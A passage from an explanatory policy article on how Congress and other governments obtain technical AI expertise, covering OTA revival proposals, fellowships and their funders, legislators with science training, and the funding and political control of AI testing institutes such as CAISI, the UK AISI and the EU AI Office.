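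Supporters of a separate office answer that auditors and technology analysts have different skills. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, pointed out in 1995 that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates, compared with 4% of GAO's, but that was before GAO had its science team. A more current worry is GAO's budget. In 2025, House Republicans proposed cutting it by 49%, and the head of GAO warned that he would have to reduce investment in science and technology. But a Congress willing to halve GAO's budget might not fund a revived OTA for long either.

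The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) is a cheaper proposal. This draft bill would give Congress a science and technology adviser, whom congressional leaders would choose from six employees of GAO and the Congressional Research Service. The adviser's office would answer questions, help committees hire specialists and lend them staff. It would duplicate less existing work than a new OTA would. But it would also hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders, who already have plenty of access to Congress, and either chamber could dismiss the adviser without the other's agreement.

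Earlier revival bills attracted fewer and fewer co-sponsors. Duffany counts 51 for the version in the 2019–2020 Congress, 31 for the next and 11 for the one after that. The 2026 bill had about two months before the session ended, and its sponsors will have to start again in January if it doesn't pass. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that Congress could fund its support agencies at any level it liked. Voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to argue for more. This may partly answer R Street's question about why legislators cut their own staff budgets.

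A simpler option for the new Democratic majorities is to revive OTA. Because the 1972 law still exists, they could do this by putting money for OTA in the annual bill that funds Congress, though President Trump would have to sign it.

### Fellows in congressional offices

Fellowships are a faster way to get technical people into Congress. TechCongress puts technologists in members' offices and has placed more than 100 fellows since 2016. One fellow, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian, stayed to advise Senator Ron Wyden on privacy and cybersecurity. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

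The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, trains mid-career government staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Samuel Hammond, who directs its AI policy work, told Transformer that staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

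Outside funders pay many fellows, who therefore cost the office little or nothing. A fellow is something like an information subsidy, but works inside the office and sees its drafts. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy. It also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a group of AI fellows that a scientific association had placed in the Senate. Critics feared that the foundation's money would lead Congress to focus on extinction risk, and that the companies' money would get them sympathetic staff there. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of the publication Transformer, which has written favourably about such programmes.

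Horizon denied pursuing a particular policy agenda. That may well be true, and fellows take instructions from the office where they work. But a funder can still influence policy if the programme it supports attracts or selects people who share its concerns. Fellows also need another job when their term ends, and may not want to annoy the companies or foundations that could offer one.

A programme could assign fellows by lottery if more offices wanted them than it could supply. Researchers could then compare bills from offices that did and didn't get a fellow, with independent experts counting the technical mistakes. They could also check whether offices with fellows moved toward the funder's views, since a programme might improve the bills and still shift their politics.

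Kosar broadly favours privately funded fellowships, particularly when they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress relies on the private sector for staff "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself?"

### Legislators with science training

A few legislators can judge technical claims without help. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Foster is a physicist. According to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024), earlier research found that state legislators with scientific training often champion evidence-based policies and act as trusted sources for their colleagues. The lab planned to send these legislators AI policy briefs and then track the bills they sponsored and their public statements.

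In Zelizer's experiment, briefing one legislator had nearly as large an effect on an officemate as on the legislator, which makes it plausible that a colleague's knowledge spreads. But he briefed legislators regardless of their background, so his result doesn't show that a physicist is a better source than anyone else. The planned AI project could show what trained legislators do after receiving a brief. To learn whether the brief caused their actions, the researchers would have to withhold it from some of them at random.

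Scientific training doesn't determine a legislator's policy goals. Obernolte supports federal preemption of many state rules for AI developers, while Foster is among the members most worried about AI safety. They agree that Congress needs more technical staff, and both sponsored the bill to revive OTA.

### Government institutes that test AI

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed other people's research. That approach is less adequate for frontier models, because they change quickly and developers control access to them before release. Some governments have therefore set up bodies that test the models directly.

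**The United States.** The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and employs researchers such as Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's language models.

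In June 2026, CAISI had a good opportunity to affect the government's decision to force the shutdown of Fable and Mythos. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the evaluations seem to have had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also played only a minor part in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

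This makes the June order look less like simple ignorance. The government had people who could have compared Fable with other models, and may have had some of their results. The officials who made the decision either didn't ask for that comparison or gave it little weight.

**The United Kingdom.** The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to regulate companies either, but Transformer considers it more influential. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so AISI's findings can quickly reach the person who can act on them.

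At least one official's change of position has a documented link to AISI. Burnham cited its letter when he called for a global agreement on AI, though the letter was probably one of several reasons for his position. Britain still has no law that follows from it.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has a stronger position than AISI or CAISI because the Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a formal alert about a model that may pose a systemic risk. The Commission doesn't have to agree, but it can place the model under stricter rules in response. An alert that led to such a decision would be very clear evidence that technical advice had changed how the law applied to a model.

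The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Like OTA's assessments, it makes no policy recommendations. This helps governments with different policies accept the same summary of the evidence, but it makes the report's influence hard to trace, because an official who reads it and then supports an audit requirement may have got the idea from someone else.

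### What expertise costs

The sums being debated in the United States are small compared with what AI companies spend. In 2025, Meta's spending on federal lobbying alone was more than twice CAISI's annual appropriation.

| Body or proposal | Yearly funding |
|---|---|
| OTA when it closed | $22 million (about $45 million today) |
| Latest request to revive OTA | $6 million |
| Graves's estimate for a modern OTA | about $100 million |
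| CAISI in 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| House bill to write CAISI into law | $20 million |
| UK AISI | roughly $80–90 million |

The last figure is inferred from two comparisons. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, counting the loan. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's appropriation at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Although the ratios differ, they imply nearly the same amount.

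Salaries are a large part of the problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty". The UK has exempted AISI from the usual limits on civil service pay. The proposed adviser to Congress would earn a little over $200,000 a year, which is high for a public official but well below what a leading AI company can offer in pay and shares.

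Short tours would let researchers work for the government without giving up a career in industry. But people would keep leaving with what they had learned, and some testers would be judging the products of a past or future employer. Higher salaries would reduce that conflict of interest only if people stayed. If one tester cost $500,000 a year including computing and overheads (an invented figure), CAISI's $10 million would pay for 20 testers, and Obernolte's preferred budget of about $100 million would pay for about 200.

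### Who controls the experts?

Money doesn't guarantee that officials will listen to experts or that the experts will keep their jobs. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. It had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. Excluding people who have worked at AI companies reduces one kind of conflict of interest, but also rules out many who know how to test a frontier model.

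In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to The Information, as summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

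The other bodies are also exposed to politics, though in different ways.

| Body | What it rests on | Who can rename, move or close it | Must anyone act on its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | A 1972 statute | Congress, which stopped its funding | No |
| CAISSI | A decision by the administration | The administration | No |
| UK AISI | A government department | Ministers, who renamed it in 2025 | No |
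| EU AI Office | A Commission decision, with duties in the AI Act | The Commission, but it can't drop the duties | Not automatically, but the Commission can enforce the Act |
| International AI Safety Report | An agreement among governments | The governments that support it | No |

A House bill, which the science committee approved unanimously in June, would write CAISSI into law. Transformer argues that this would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish and might attract more talent. It probably would, but a statute, a bipartisan board and prominent Republican defenders didn't stop Congress from closing OTA by cutting off its funding. A law would therefore protect CAISSI more from a commerce secretary than from Congress.

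It is also unclear whether moving the centre closer to the White House will help. Defenders of the move told the Associated Press that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. In June the officials who made the decision could ignore the centre's tests, which might be harder if the testers worked nearby. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry.

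CAISI has stopped publishing its test results, so if the White House restricts a model, outsiders can't tell whether the tests changed the decision or officials had already made up their minds. The centre could publish its results a few months later, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Congress could then compare what the testers found with what the White House did.
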